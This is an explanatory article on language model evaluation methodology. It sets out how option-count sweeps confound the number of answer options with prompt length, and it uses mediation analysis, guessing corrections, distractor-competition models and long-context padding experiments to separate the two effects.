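# Separating the effect of option count from the effect of prompt length in language model evaluations

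## Why can a plain sweep of option count not show what caused the drop in accuracy?

An option-count sweep gives a language model the same multiple-choice questions several times, adding answer options each time, and records how accuracy changes. Accuracy usually falls, but each added option also makes the prompt longer, so the drop could come from the number of options or the length of the prompt. Most experiments that try to separate these effects date from 2025 and 2026.

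Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The programs that split text into tokens, called tokenizers, do it differently, so a token count is hard to interpret without the tokenizer's name. The prompt length, L, is the number of tokens in the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. For many current models that is hundreds of thousands, far more than any ordinary exam question needs. But a model may not make good use of everything in its window, so length is still a plausible cause of errors.

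In a multiple-choice evaluation, the prompt contains a question and a numbered list of options, one correct and the rest distractors. The model replies with a number, a script compares it with the answer key, and accuracy is the share of matches. The option count, N, is the number of options the model may choose from in one prompt. Benchmarks have usually kept N at four or five, but recent sweeps go much higher. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) raised it from 5 to 160, and to 640 on one medical dataset.

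### How the prompt grows with the list

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one misspelled sentence in a list of Korean sentences, with the correctly spelled sentences as distractors. They used the same 30 misspelled sentences at 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 options. For each misspelled sentence at each option count, they ran 1,000 trials, drawing new distractors and reshuffling the list every time. This design keeps the target fixed and averages out the effects of which distractors are drawn and where the answer appears. Every model was less accurate with 100 options than with 4, and Lee and Son give interference from many confusable sentences and the length of the prompt as rival explanations.

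The length follows a simple equation:

L(N) = L0 + N × (average tokens per option)

Here L0 is the length of the fixed part of the prompt, which consists of the instructions and the question. With the easier of their two distractor pools, Lee and Son counted 262 tokens at N = 4 and 2,390 at N = 100, using the cl100k_base tokenizer. Dividing the difference by the 96 added options gives about 22 tokens per option and leaves about 173 for L0. The equation predicts 395, 617 and 1,282 tokens at the three counts in between. The measured averages were 392, 611 and 1,267, so a straight line fits the prompt lengths to within about 1%.

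The number of tokens each option adds depends on the material. It is about 29 in Lee and Son's harder pool, where sentences tend to be longer because the difficulty score partly counts words and word parts. Across the six datasets that Lin and colleagues used, the average option ranged from 8.8 tokens for classifying scientific papers to 116.4 for medical diagnosis. Going from 5 to 160 options adds roughly 1,400 tokens in the first task and 18,000 in the second.

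Comparing a diagnosis task with a paper-classification task that has the same option counts but different prompt lengths does not separate the two effects, because the tasks also differ in subject, difficulty and how confusable their distractors are. If accuracy falls faster in one of them, length is only one of several possible causes.

### One line through a plane

Picture a plane with option count along one axis and prompt length along the other. Every possible prompt sits somewhere on it. Accuracy is a surface above the plane, some function f(N, L), and the aim is to learn how the surface slopes in each direction. A plain sweep only ever visits the points (N, L0 + 22N), which form a single line. The slope it measures along that line is, by the chain rule,

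dA/dN = ∂f/∂N + 22 × ∂f/∂L

where A is the accuracy that the sweep records. The first term on the right is what an extra option does at a fixed length. The second is what 22 extra tokens do at a fixed option count. The sweep supplies the sum and nothing else, so there is one equation with two unknowns. More questions, or more values of N, make the estimate of the sum more precise without splitting it. Nor does it help to put both N and L into a regression, because L carries almost no information that N doesn't already carry. The only exception is the few tokens by which one random draw of sentences outweighs another, and those differences come bundled with different sentences.

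Two hypothetical models both score 95% at N = 4 and 70% at N = 100 on prompts like the Korean ones. The count-limited model loses about 0.26 percentage points for each added option, regardless of prompt length. The length-limited model loses about 1.2 points for every 100 added tokens, regardless of the number of options. Because each option adds 22 tokens, both models lose the same amount of accuracy at every step of the sweep.

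| Prompt | Tokens | Count-limited model | Length-limited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 options | 262 | 95% | 95% |
| 50 options | 1,267 | 83% | 83% |
| 100 options | 2,390 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 options plus 2,128 tokens of irrelevant text | 2,390 | 95% | 70% |

The two models have the same accuracy in the first three rows. They differ only in the last row, where added text (padding) lengthens the N = 4 prompt without changing its question or options. These models are the two extremes, and a model that lost 10 of its 25 points to length and 15 to option count would produce the same curve in the first three rows, as would a model with any other split.

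Are count and length really so different, given that options are made of tokens? There is a mechanical reason to think they can be. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, starts from softmax attention, the step in which a model distributes weight over the tokens it has read. If the relevant passage has a score s\*, its share of the weight is

a\* = e^(s\*) / (e^(s\*) + Σ e^(s_j))

where the sum runs over everything else in the prompt. One rival passage with an equal score cuts the share from nearly all to a half. A thousand tokens that each score ten units lower still leave the relevant passage about 96%. So a long stretch of dissimilar text might cost little and a short list of lookalikes a great deal. The formula alone doesn't settle what happens in a real model with many layers, but it does make the two causes separable in principle.

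Research on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents related to a question and gives them to the model along with it, has the same problem. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) observed in *More Documents, Same Length* that the token count in earlier studies rose with the number of documents, "thus conflating" the difficulty of long text with the difficulty of many documents. Liu describes the reverse problem in research on length: "Length, however, never grows alone." Every added token is also added content, so earlier studies that lengthened the prompt with realistic material cannot show whether the length or the material lowered performance.

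### Length is a mediator, not a confounder

Researchers often call prompt length a confound in these sweeps. This is harmless if they only mean that prompt length and option count changed together. But the word has a narrower meaning in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, and prompt length doesn't fit that meaning here.

A confounder is a common cause of the exposure, the variable whose effect is being studied, and the outcome. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of age in a study of whether Alzheimer's disease shortens life. Age makes both the disease and death more likely, so it can create the appearance of an effect or distort a real one. A confounder has to come before the exposure, and *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) admits only "pre-exposure"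 variables in its formal definition. Prompt length is not a confounder in this sense, because it does not influence the experimenter's choice of N and is determined only when the options are written out.

Prompt length fits the definition of a mediator, a variable that the exposure changes and that in turn changes the outcome. In Schuler and colleagues' example, income and education influence diet, which then influences heart disease. Here, option count changes prompt length, which in turn changes accuracy, and option count may also affect accuracy in other ways.

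Because prompt length is a mediator, the raw curve correctly shows the total effect of adding options, including any effect of the longer prompt. Correcting for length would instead estimate the effect of adding options with length held fixed. If length were a confounder, the raw curve would misrepresent the effect of adding options, and correcting for length would fix it.

The two answers can differ greatly, and not always in the expected direction. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) simulated a study of education and breast cancer with smoking as a mediator. Higher education raised the risk of cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Adjusting for smoking raised the estimate to 13 points, because it removed the protection that education gave by reducing smoking. Similarly, if extra text helped a model, a comparison at equal length would show a larger loss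 than the model's users would see in practice.

### Total effect and direct effect

The total effect of option count is the change in accuracy from adding options and letting the prompt grow. The direct effect is the change from adding options while holding prompt length fixed. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives a numerical example. X affects Y directly with strength 0.35, and also through a mediator in two steps of strength 0.2 and 0.65. The indirect effect is 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13, so the total effect is 0.35 + 0.13 = 0.48. A regression of Y on X alone recovers the total effect, but if the regression also includes the mediator, the coefficient on X is only the direct effect, 0.35.

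That tidy sum assumes straight-line relationships. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, points out that in nonlinear systems the direct effect generally depends on the value at which one holds the mediator. A model might cope with 100 options in a short prompt and lose track of them in a long one. A direct effect therefore needs a stated length. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, write that into the definition of what they call the controlled direct effect. In the terms of a sweep from 4 to 100 options, it is

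direct effect at length L = accuracy(100, L) − accuracy(4, L)

For the Korean prompts, L cannot be 262, because a hundred sentences of 22 tokens each will not fit. The short prompt has to come up to the length of the long one. The total then splits into two measurable pieces:

accuracy(100, 2,390) − accuracy(4, 262) = [accuracy(100, 2,390) − accuracy(4, 2,390)] + [accuracy(4, 2,390) − accuracy(4, 262)]

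The first bracket is the direct effect of option count at 2,390 tokens, and the second is the effect of length alone at four options. The brackets are −25 and 0 points for the count-limited model, and 0 and −25 points for the length-limited model. A plain sweep has no four-option prompt of 2,390 tokens, so it doesn't measure the middle quantity, accuracy(4, 2,390), and no statistical adjustment can recover it from the sweep's data.

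Cinelli and colleagues note that an experiment can vary both a treatment and its mediator if the experimenter can set the mediator directly. This is often impossible in medicine. Nobody can assign a patient a level of motivation, for example, and Pearl explains that some versions of the direct effect would require testing the same patients twice, with and without the treatment. In language model evaluations, the treatment is option count and the mediator is prompt length, which is easy to set. The same model can also answer the same question at two lengths with no memory of the first attempt. Choosing the padding is harder, because the added tokens may have an effect of their own.

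### Who needs which

Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, advise researchers to choose which effect to estimate based on what they want to learn. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. Someone deciding whether to approve the drug, given how people actually take aspirin, needs the total effect. To decide whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during the treatment, they would need the drug's direct effect with and without aspirin.

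A company that uses a model to sort customer messages into categories may wonder whether to offer it 20 categories or 100. It needs to know the total effect of adding categories, including the effect of the extra text, because in use the shorter list won't be padded to match the longer one. A plain sweep measures this total effect, provided that the options in the sweep are about as long as the company's own. A curve measured with 22-token options is a poor guide to a system with 116-token options unless length turns out not to reduce accuracy.

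The direct effect of option count matters to people who want to explain the failure, or who could change option count and prompt length separately. Suppose the company can halve either the number of categories or the length of each description. Either change shrinks the prompt to about 1,280 tokens. For the length-limited model, either change raises accuracy from 70% to 83%. For the count-limited model, halving the number of categories produces the same 13-point gain, but shortening the descriptions produces none. The company could run a flawless plain sweep on either model and still not know which change to make. Levy and colleagues describe a similar choice for retrieval systems, between short extracts from many documents and long extracts from few.

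*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues against speaking of "the" direct effect, since an effect is direct only relative to a named mediator. Holding prompt length fixed removes only the part of the effect that operates through length. A longer list of options also lowers the score expected from random guessing and makes a really tempting distractor more likely to appear. Both remain part of the direct effect of option count, however well an experimenter matches the lengths.

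## What else changes when options are added?

Even at a fixed prompt length, increasing the number of options from 4 to 100 cuts a random guesser's expected score from 25% to 1%. It also raises the number of wrong options from 3 to 99, moves the correct option further down the list on average, and can change how a script extracts the answer. If a model's score still drops when prompt length is held fixed, the drop therefore has several possible causes.

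### Chance falls as 1/N

The usual correction for guessing rescales accuracy, A, so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1:

chance-normalised accuracy = (A − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

In *Rigel-Ladon*, for example, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) tested Laya, a small neural network that reads a text, a question and a list of options in one pass and returns a probability for each option. On a question that sorts customer-support messages by topic, the released version of Laya scored 95.2% with two options and 73.7% with twelve. The chance levels are 50% and 8.3%, so the normalised scores are (0.952 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 90% and (0.737 − 0.083) / 0.917 = 71%. If only the chance level had changed, the raw score would have fallen to about 91%, not 73.7%.

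The formula assumes that the model can identify the answer to some share k of the questions and picks uniformly at random on the rest. Accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/N, and solving for k gives the normalised score. This score is misleading when the model can rule out only some of the wrong options. A model that always rules out half of the options and guesses among the others scores 50% at N = 4 and 2% at N = 100. The normalised score falls from 33% to 1%, even though the model is equally good at ruling options out in both cases.

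The effect of adding options also depends on the scoring script. The script in *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a harder version of the widely used MMLU exam benchmark, picks an option at random when it can't find an answer in the model's reply. With N options, each such reply earns 1/N of a point on average. If a script marks these replies wrong instead, subtracting 1/N to correct for guessing takes away too much.

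### More distractors, more ways to lose

Suppose a model compares the correct option with each distractor in a question with N options, and picks the correct one 99% of the time. If the comparisons are independent, accuracy is 0.99^(N−1), which falls from 97% at N = 4 to 37% at N = 100 even if prompt length has no effect.

Real questions differ in difficulty, so accuracy falls more slowly as options are added than it would if all questions were equally hard. Let u be the probability that the correct option on a particular question beats a randomly drawn distractor. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017) shows that expected accuracy with N options is the (N−1)st moment of a distribution, which here means the average of u^(N−1) over the questions. If u is 1 on half of the questions and 0.98 on the other half, the model wins 99% of pairs and scores 97% at N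 = 4, just as it would if u were 0.99 on every question. At N = 100, it scores 57% instead of 37%. The proof assumes that the distractors come independently from one population and that the classifier learned a separate scoring function for each class. The second assumption is doubtful for a language model, which reads all the options together.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model choices made under noise, treats the competition differently. Each option produces an internal response of some strength, and the chooser takes the strongest. The distractors' strengths follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correct option's strength follows the same distribution shifted up by d′. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, give the standard formula:

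accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d′) [Φ(x)]^(N−1) dx

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The first factor is the probability density of the correct option's strength at x, and the second is the probability that all N − 1 distractors fall below x. The formula already accounts for guessing, because it gives exactly 1/N when d′ = 0.

Winning 99% of pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 3.29, which gives an accuracy of about 97% at N = 4 and 77% at N = 100. The accuracy at N = 100 is much higher than the 37% from the independent calculation because the correct option has one strength per question. When that strength is high, the option beats nearly every distractor, whereas the independent calculation draws a new strength for each comparison. The difference is already clear with three or four alternatives. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions*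 gives an example in which accuracy is 74%, 64% and 58% with two, three and four alternatives, while independent comparisons would give 74%, 55% and 41%. *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors* describes how psychologists use the same theory to explain why people searching a display for a target make more mistakes as distractors are added. In this explanation, each extra object adds noise.

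Another baseline comes from the softmax, the function that turns option scores into probabilities. If there are N options and all distractors have the same score, the odds of the correct option against all the distractors combined are its odds against one distractor divided by N − 1. A model that picks the correct option over a single distractor 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1, which fall to 33 to 1 with 4 options and 1 to 1 with 100.

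| Assumption, with 99% of pairs won in every case | N = 4 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent comparisons, all questions equally hard | 97% | 37% |
| Softmax with identical distractors | 97% | 50% |
| Independent comparisons, half of the questions never missed | 97% | 57% |
| Signal detection | 97% | 77% |

The assumptions imply indistinguishable scores at N = 4 but scores 40 points apart at N = 100. An experimenter therefore can't use a score at four options to calculate the loss expected from competition at a hundred, then attribute the remaining loss to prompt length.

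### An option-count law for one small model

Khan and colleagues took the softmax baseline and let the data decide how fast the odds fall:

log-odds of a correct answer = a − c × log(N − 1)

A slope c of 1 means that every distractor competes equally, and a slope of 0 means that extra options have no effect. The expected slope was between the two, since a few confusable distractors probably cause most of the errors.

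For each draw, they shuffled the distractors once and took the first N − 1 along with the correct option, so the option sets were nested, with every list containing all the shorter ones. They put the correct option in a random position. They ran the released version of Laya and a version they had fine-tuned themselves on four pools of questions: 12 support topics, 12 human-resources departments, a merged pool of 24 labels, and a pool of 35 labels from five different sources.

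The fitted slope fell between 0.68 and 0.88 for both versions on all four pools. On the support topics, for example, accuracy with two options was 95.2%, or odds of about 20 to 1. With a slope of 0.83, going to twelve options divides those odds by 11^0.83, or about 7.3, leaving 2.7 to 1. These odds correspond to an accuracy of 73%, and the measured accuracy was 73.7%.

Khan and colleagues also tested the law on option counts they hadn't used to fit it. They fitted it to lists of up to six options, excluding the 35-label pool, and predicted accuracy at 7 to 12 options with an average error of 0.6 points. On the 24-label pool, the same fit was off by 1.2 points at 16 to 24 options, while a straight line in log N was off by 6.7. The slope also carried over between tasks. Using the slope from the support topics and only the two-option accuracy on the human-resources question, they predicted accuracy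 at every other option count on that question with an average error of 0.3 points for the fine-tuned version and 0.7 for the released one.

The law overestimated scores on the 35-label pool. With all 35 options, it predicted 50% for the released version and 69% for the fine-tuned one, but they scored 42% and 54%. The fit for this pool used only two points, N = 2 and N = 4. The fine-tuned version's score at N = 35 also varied from 30% to 80% depending on the source of the message. Labels from different sources may overlap, but the researchers didn't test whether that caused the errors.

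Nested sets hold the question, the correct option and the earlier distractors fixed, but the prompt gets longer as options are added, so the slope includes any effect of prompt length. That effect was probably small here. The support topics are 3 to 5 tokens long, so the prompt grew by roughly 30 to 50 tokens while the released version lost 21.5 points.

Khan and colleagues got better evidence from a separate test, in which Laya chose between the correct option and each distractor in its own two-option question. They counted how often Laya chose the correct option in every pair. With all twelve support topics, the released version did so in 74.8% of the sets, and its accuracy on the full list was 73.9%. Across both versions and three pools, the two figures differed by 0.7 to 4.7 points, and full-list accuracy was the higher figure in five of the six comparisons. Two-option prompts are short,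 so if length had done much damage, full-list accuracy should have been clearly lower than the pairwise figure. The two tests agree less closely on individual questions. In 22% to 38% of the errors on the full list, Laya had chosen the correct option in every pair.

These results come from one family of small encoders, which return probabilities and don't generate text. A large generative model could have a different slope, or no constant slope. A language model wrote and labelled the test messages, and the distractors were drawn at random from each pool rather than chosen to be hard.

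### Do extra options leave the old ones alone?

The softmax baseline with fixed scores predicts independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding a third option should not change the odds between the first two. In Laya, however, the odds of the correct option against a fixed distractor rose by a factor of 1.3 to 7.9 with every doubling of N, depending on the version and the pool. This fits a slope below 1.

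*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a larger, pre-registered test on Jev, a commercial service that also returns a probability for each option. The test started with the correct option and the strongest wrong one, then added others. Adding a single off-topic option typically shifted the odds between the original pair by a factor of about 1.2, even though the added option received at most 0.1% of the probability. The shift grew steadily with the logarithm of N and reached a factor of about 2.8 at 255 options. An added option that resembled the wrong answer drew probability away from it, which helped the correct one. This effect was stronger when the added option came first in the list.

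Accuracy changed little by comparison. It fell from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255 when the added options were off-topic, but by only 1.5 points when Rajput and colleagues added all the labels from the same domain first. Options that were obviously irrelevant therefore reduced this model's accuracy more, so an experimenter can't assume they are a neutral way to lengthen a list.

Jev lost little when 253 options were added, while Laya lost 21.5 points when ten were added. The models and tasks differ, but the designs suggest a reason. Jev's list included the strongest distractor from the start. Laya's lists were random, so with twelve labels the strongest distractor appeared in about one in eleven two-option lists and in every twelve-option list. Khan and colleagues found that this distractor matters most. Its strength predicted Laya's errors with a score of 0.83 to 0.96, where 0.5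 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for the number of distractors that beat the correct option when paired with it. Much of the apparent effect of option count may therefore come from the growing chance that one particular distractor is on the list.

Rajput and colleagues also added up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call, leaving the options unchanged, and the probabilities barely changed. This would be evidence against length as a cause if Jev processes the whole call as one text, but the service may well process each question separately.

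### When the questions change too

Benchmarks that expand their option lists usually change other things at the same time. MMLU-Pro increased MMLU's four options to as many as ten, and accuracy fell by 16% to 33%. GPT-4o, for example, scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. But Wang and colleagues also removed 5,886 of the 13,937 original questions because most of the small models they tried had answered them correctly, and 43% of the final benchmark came from new sources. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the six extra distractors, with instructions to make them plausible. Harder questions, harder distractors and a longer list all contribute to the drop, and nobody can tell from the two scores how much each one matters. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) uses a dataset called MMLU-Robust, which adds still more plausible distractors to MMLU-Pro to make it harder.

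Writing more distractors also raises the risk that one of them is right. Wang and colleagues found 1,953 such distractors in their review of the questions taken from MMLU, and removing them left 17% of the benchmark's questions with fewer than ten options. Without such a review, accuracy falls as options are added partly because more questions have a correct option marked wrong.

Small changes to an otherwise identical question are easier to interpret. In *SinhalaMMLU*, Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues (2025) took five-option questions from Sri Lankan school-leaving exams and removed one wrong option from each at random. Raw accuracy rose for all six models. The last two columns below are calculated from the raw scores. The final column uses a slope of 0.75, which Khan and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb for Laya.

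| Model | 5 options | 4 options | Chance-normalised, 5 → 4 options | 4 options, predicted with slope 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.1% | 66.1% | 50.1% → 54.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 62.2% | 45.9% → 49.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.7% | 41.0% | 19.7% → 21.3% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 34.2% | 39.4% | 17.8% → 19.3% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.8% | 34.7% | 13.5% → 13.0% | 35.6% |
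| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 22.4% | 26.8% | 3.0% → 2.4% | 26.3% |

LLaMA-3.1-70B gained 4.4 raw points, but its chance-corrected score fell, so its improvement is what guessing from a shorter list would produce. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score still rose after the same correction. The predictions are within a point of all six scores, but going from five options to four is far too small a change to test the law. The comparison does show that gains of this size can be explained without the slightly shorter prompt.

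Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, compared five options with eleven on 300 arithmetic word problems and 300 questions about a short list of facts. They used three types of arithmetic distractor, such as a number 5% away from the right answer, and tripled the number of each type in the longer list, so the mix stayed the same. On arithmetic, the change made no significant difference to GPT-4o or to two small Llama models. Gemma 7B lost 21.7 points in the condition where the last option, "Something else", was never correct.

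Song and colleagues also checked the reasoning by hand. In that condition, the share of problems that Gemma reasoned through correctly fell by only 5 points, so most of its loss came from choosing an option. The length of the list should have little effect on a model that works out the number first and then looks for it in the list. On the factual questions, all five models scored significantly differently depending on the length of the list, and usually did better with the shorter one. Song and colleagues cite earlier work that found no significant difference between two, three and four options. Guessing alone should produce different scores at those option counts, so a null result at small N may reflect limited statistical power or a task in which the options hardly matter.

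### Position, labels and options that get cut off

In a randomly ordered list, the correct option sits on average at position 2.5 when there are four options and at position 50.5 when there are a hundred. If a model favours the top of the list, its accuracy therefore falls as options are added. Shuffling spreads this position effect evenly over the questions but does not remove it. The evidence for a position effect in Laya is mixed. Khan and colleagues planned to test the spread of accuracy between positions, and found an effect in one of six cases. They added a test for a trend afterwards, and found that accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower at the last position than at the first in four of the six. Larger models also favoured early positions in sweeps at 100 and 160 options.

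Answer labels also change. Letters run out after 26 options, and a number such as 57 may be one token or two, depending on the tokenizer. This matters when a script checks only the start of the reply. Pramodya and colleagues score closed models on the first token they generate, which works for five options with one-token labels. With labels from 1 to 100 and a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits, a first token of "1" could mean option 1, any option from 10 to 19, or option 100. The resulting errors would look like an effect of option count.

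Software can also shorten the options before the model reads them. Laya by default allows 192 tokens for the instruction and all the options together. When the options don't fit, it cuts text from the end of each one to leave at most 176/N tokens, rounded down, where N is the number of options and the minimum limit is four tokens. The limit is 11 tokens per option at N = 16 and 7 at N = 24. Other evaluations skip prompts that exceed the context limit, which changes the set of questions instead.

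Khan and colleagues built a 24-option question to expose this. Each option had a meaningless name and a description of about 30 tokens that ended with the words identifying it. The default setting cut all of those words. The four versions of Laya they tried scored between 2.6% and 4.9%, where chance was 4.2%. With ordinary names and short descriptions that fitted the limit, the same versions scored 67% to 82% at 24 options. Laya's built-in warning did not trigger because it only detects options that become identical after cutting, and the meaningless names kept them distinct.

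Increasing the limit to 768 tokens preserved 57% of the identifying words and raised accuracy to between 17% and 56%. At 1,536 tokens nothing was cut, but three of the four versions did worse than at 768. The option count was 24 throughout, so extra distractors can't explain the drop. The researchers suspect that accuracy fell because the option list was now much longer than any in Laya's training data, but they didn't test this.

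The truncated questions also show how badly the guessing assumption can fail. The correct options for the 273 human-resources messages were all in the second half of the list, and no version got any of those messages right. Uniform guessing would have got about 11 right. The chance-normalised score for those messages is −4%, below the 0% that is supposed to represent no knowledge.

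## Does a longer prompt lower accuracy when the task stays the same?

A longer prompt can lower accuracy even when the task stays the same, but the loss depends on the model, the task and the added text. Some models lose most of their accuracy when irrelevant text lengthens a prompt, and others lose none. If length did no harm, the drop in accuracy in an option-count sweep would come almost entirely from the options, and nobody would need to control for length.

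*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024), an early controlled test, asked five models true-or-false questions that required two facts, such as which room a person is in and what kind of floor that room has. Adding irrelevant text around the facts, up to a total of 3,000 tokens, lowered average accuracy from 92% to 68%. Since guessing gives 50%, the chance-normalised score fell from 84% to 36%. Passages from unrelated books mostly lowered accuracy more than passages from other questions of the same kind, which surprised the researchers. Accuracy fell even when the added text only repeated the two relevant paragraphs, so that the models didn't have to find them among irrelevant text. Some errors were replies that gave no answer, and the models also became more likely to answer "false".

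### Losses when the model can still find the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, asked whether long prompts lower accuracy only because models fail to find the relevant part. They put each task's evidence at the start of the prompt and its question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of padding between them. The tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), MMLU exam questions, short programming problems (HumanEval) and a synthetic task that asks for the sum of three numbers from a list of 50.

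A separate prompt tested retrieval by telling the model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference from the original counted as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B copied 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, both in the short prompt and with 30,000 tokens of essays in the middle, but its accuracy on the same problems fell from 63% to 39% when the essays were added.

Essay padding might distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried whitespace padding and masked padding. Masking stops the model from attending to the padding, but later tokens keep the position numbers they would have if it were visible. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind.

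| Padding | Sum of three numbers | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Whitespace between evidence and question | 48 | 7 | 20 | 32 |
| Masked tokens between evidence and question | 50 | 20 | 21 | 50 |
| Whitespace before the evidence | 20 | 7 | 19 | 18 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to option-count sweeps because it keeps the evidence and the question together. In the other rows, padding separates an MMLU question from its four options, which never happens in ordinary exam prompts. Mistral-7B, the other open model, lost 8 to 17 points with whitespace before the evidence.

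Retrieval was imperfect in some of these tests. With 30,000 tokens of essays, the rate of exact copying fell by 17 points for Llama on the summing task and by 29 points for Mistral on MMLU. A model that can copy the evidence on request may also still not use it when the prompt only asks for an answer. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

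The commercial models mostly lost less accuracy. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once and tested these models only with whitespace between the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost nothing on the summing task, 1 point on MMLU, 3 on HumanEval and 7 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 points on any task and gained 6 on GSM8K. A Claude model fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its replies probably contained no valid choice. Claude's results on the summing task and on HumanEval are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error in the published table.

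### The same length with different text

For retrieval, Liu reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Each prompt hid one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and asked for the code. Liu kept the prompt length and the statement's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. In some prompts this text was neutral, consisting of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, scored 96% to 99% with the neutral text visible and 48% to 54% with it masked. When the surrounding text consisted of other statements about secret codes, some of them about the river, accuracy was 11% to 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

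These results undermine masking as a test of length. If accuracy doesn't fall when the added text is visible but falls 46 points when it is masked, the masking causes the loss. Liu's explanation is that masking leaves a gap in the positions. During training, a model learns to relate passages that are thousands of positions apart with text between them, but it never sees passages separated by an empty gap. Liu repeated the masked MMLU test on two other models and also found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, so the result was replicated, although its interpretation is now in doubt.

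Whitespace has a similar problem. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows:

| Prompt | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| No padding | 59.1% |
| 4,096 tokens, visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| 4,096 tokens, masked neutral text | 53.9% |
| 4,096 tokens, visible whitespace | 36.0% |

The three padded prompts are equally long, so length can't explain the 21.5-point difference between neutral text and whitespace. The loss from neutral text is 1.6 points, which could easily be sampling error in a test of 1,000 questions. Thousands of spaces in a row are probably almost as rare in training data as a masked gap, although Du and colleagues chose whitespace because it seemed the least distracting padding. Liu found no such effect at 2,048 tokens, so a pilot test at that length would have missed it.

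Du and colleagues' results with essays are harder to dismiss, because the essays are ordinary visible prose. Adding 7,500 tokens of them lowered Llama's MMLU score by 21 points. Liu has no MMLU results with visible padding beyond 4,096 tokens, and accepts that length may still harm reasoning. The type of task may explain much of the disagreement. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added irrelevant text around fixed evidence and found large losses on questions that combine several facts, but comparatively stable accuracy when the answer was a single span of text, as it is in Liu's task.

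### Attention dilution

Liu's account rests on a\*, the relevant passage's share of the attention. If the padding consists of m tokens that each score g units lower than the passage, the softmax formula reduces to

a\* = 1 / (1 + m × e^(−g))

With a gap of 10, the share of attention falls from 96% at a thousand tokens to 41% at 32,000. This attention dilution means that a longer prompt has a drawback even in theory. But the gap needed to offset it grows only with the logarithm of the length, so a gap of about 13.5 brings the share at 32,000 tokens back to 96%.

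Liu measured the real share in the eight attention heads that focused most on the evidence in a short prompt. It averaged 0.51 to 0.77 in the short prompt, depending on the model, and 0.17 to 0.31 among competing statements. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost no accuracy until the share fell to about 0.35, and then its accuracy dropped quickly. Across five models, log(1/a\*) explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, while the logarithm of prompt length explained 2% to 8%. The prompts ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which limited how much variance length could explain, but the difference persisted in two models at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so the correlation doesn't prove that lost attention caused the errors.

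The retrieval result also comes from one synthetic task and models with at most 3 billion parameters. One of these models, OLMo-2-1B, was an exception. With 2,048 tokens of neutral text, its accuracy was 91%, and the probability it assigned to the correct code fell by about 43%.

### Rival statements multiply with length

In Liu's competing prompts, each added statement names one of 51 nouns at random, so longer prompts contain more statements about the river. The average number of rival codes for the river rises from 0.8 at 512 tokens to 3.2 at 2,048 and 50.5 at 32,768. The effects of count and length are therefore confounded, as they are in a plain option-count sweep.

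Comparing prompts of equal length avoids this problem. Liu sorted 2,048-token prompts by how many rivals they happened to contain and measured the loss, which is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the probability of the correct code fell. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss was 0.03 with no rival, 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.26 with five. Rivals therefore greatly reduced the probability of the correct code even when length was fixed. Statements about other nouns had very little effect, since accuracy stayed between 97% and 100% when there was no rival for the river.

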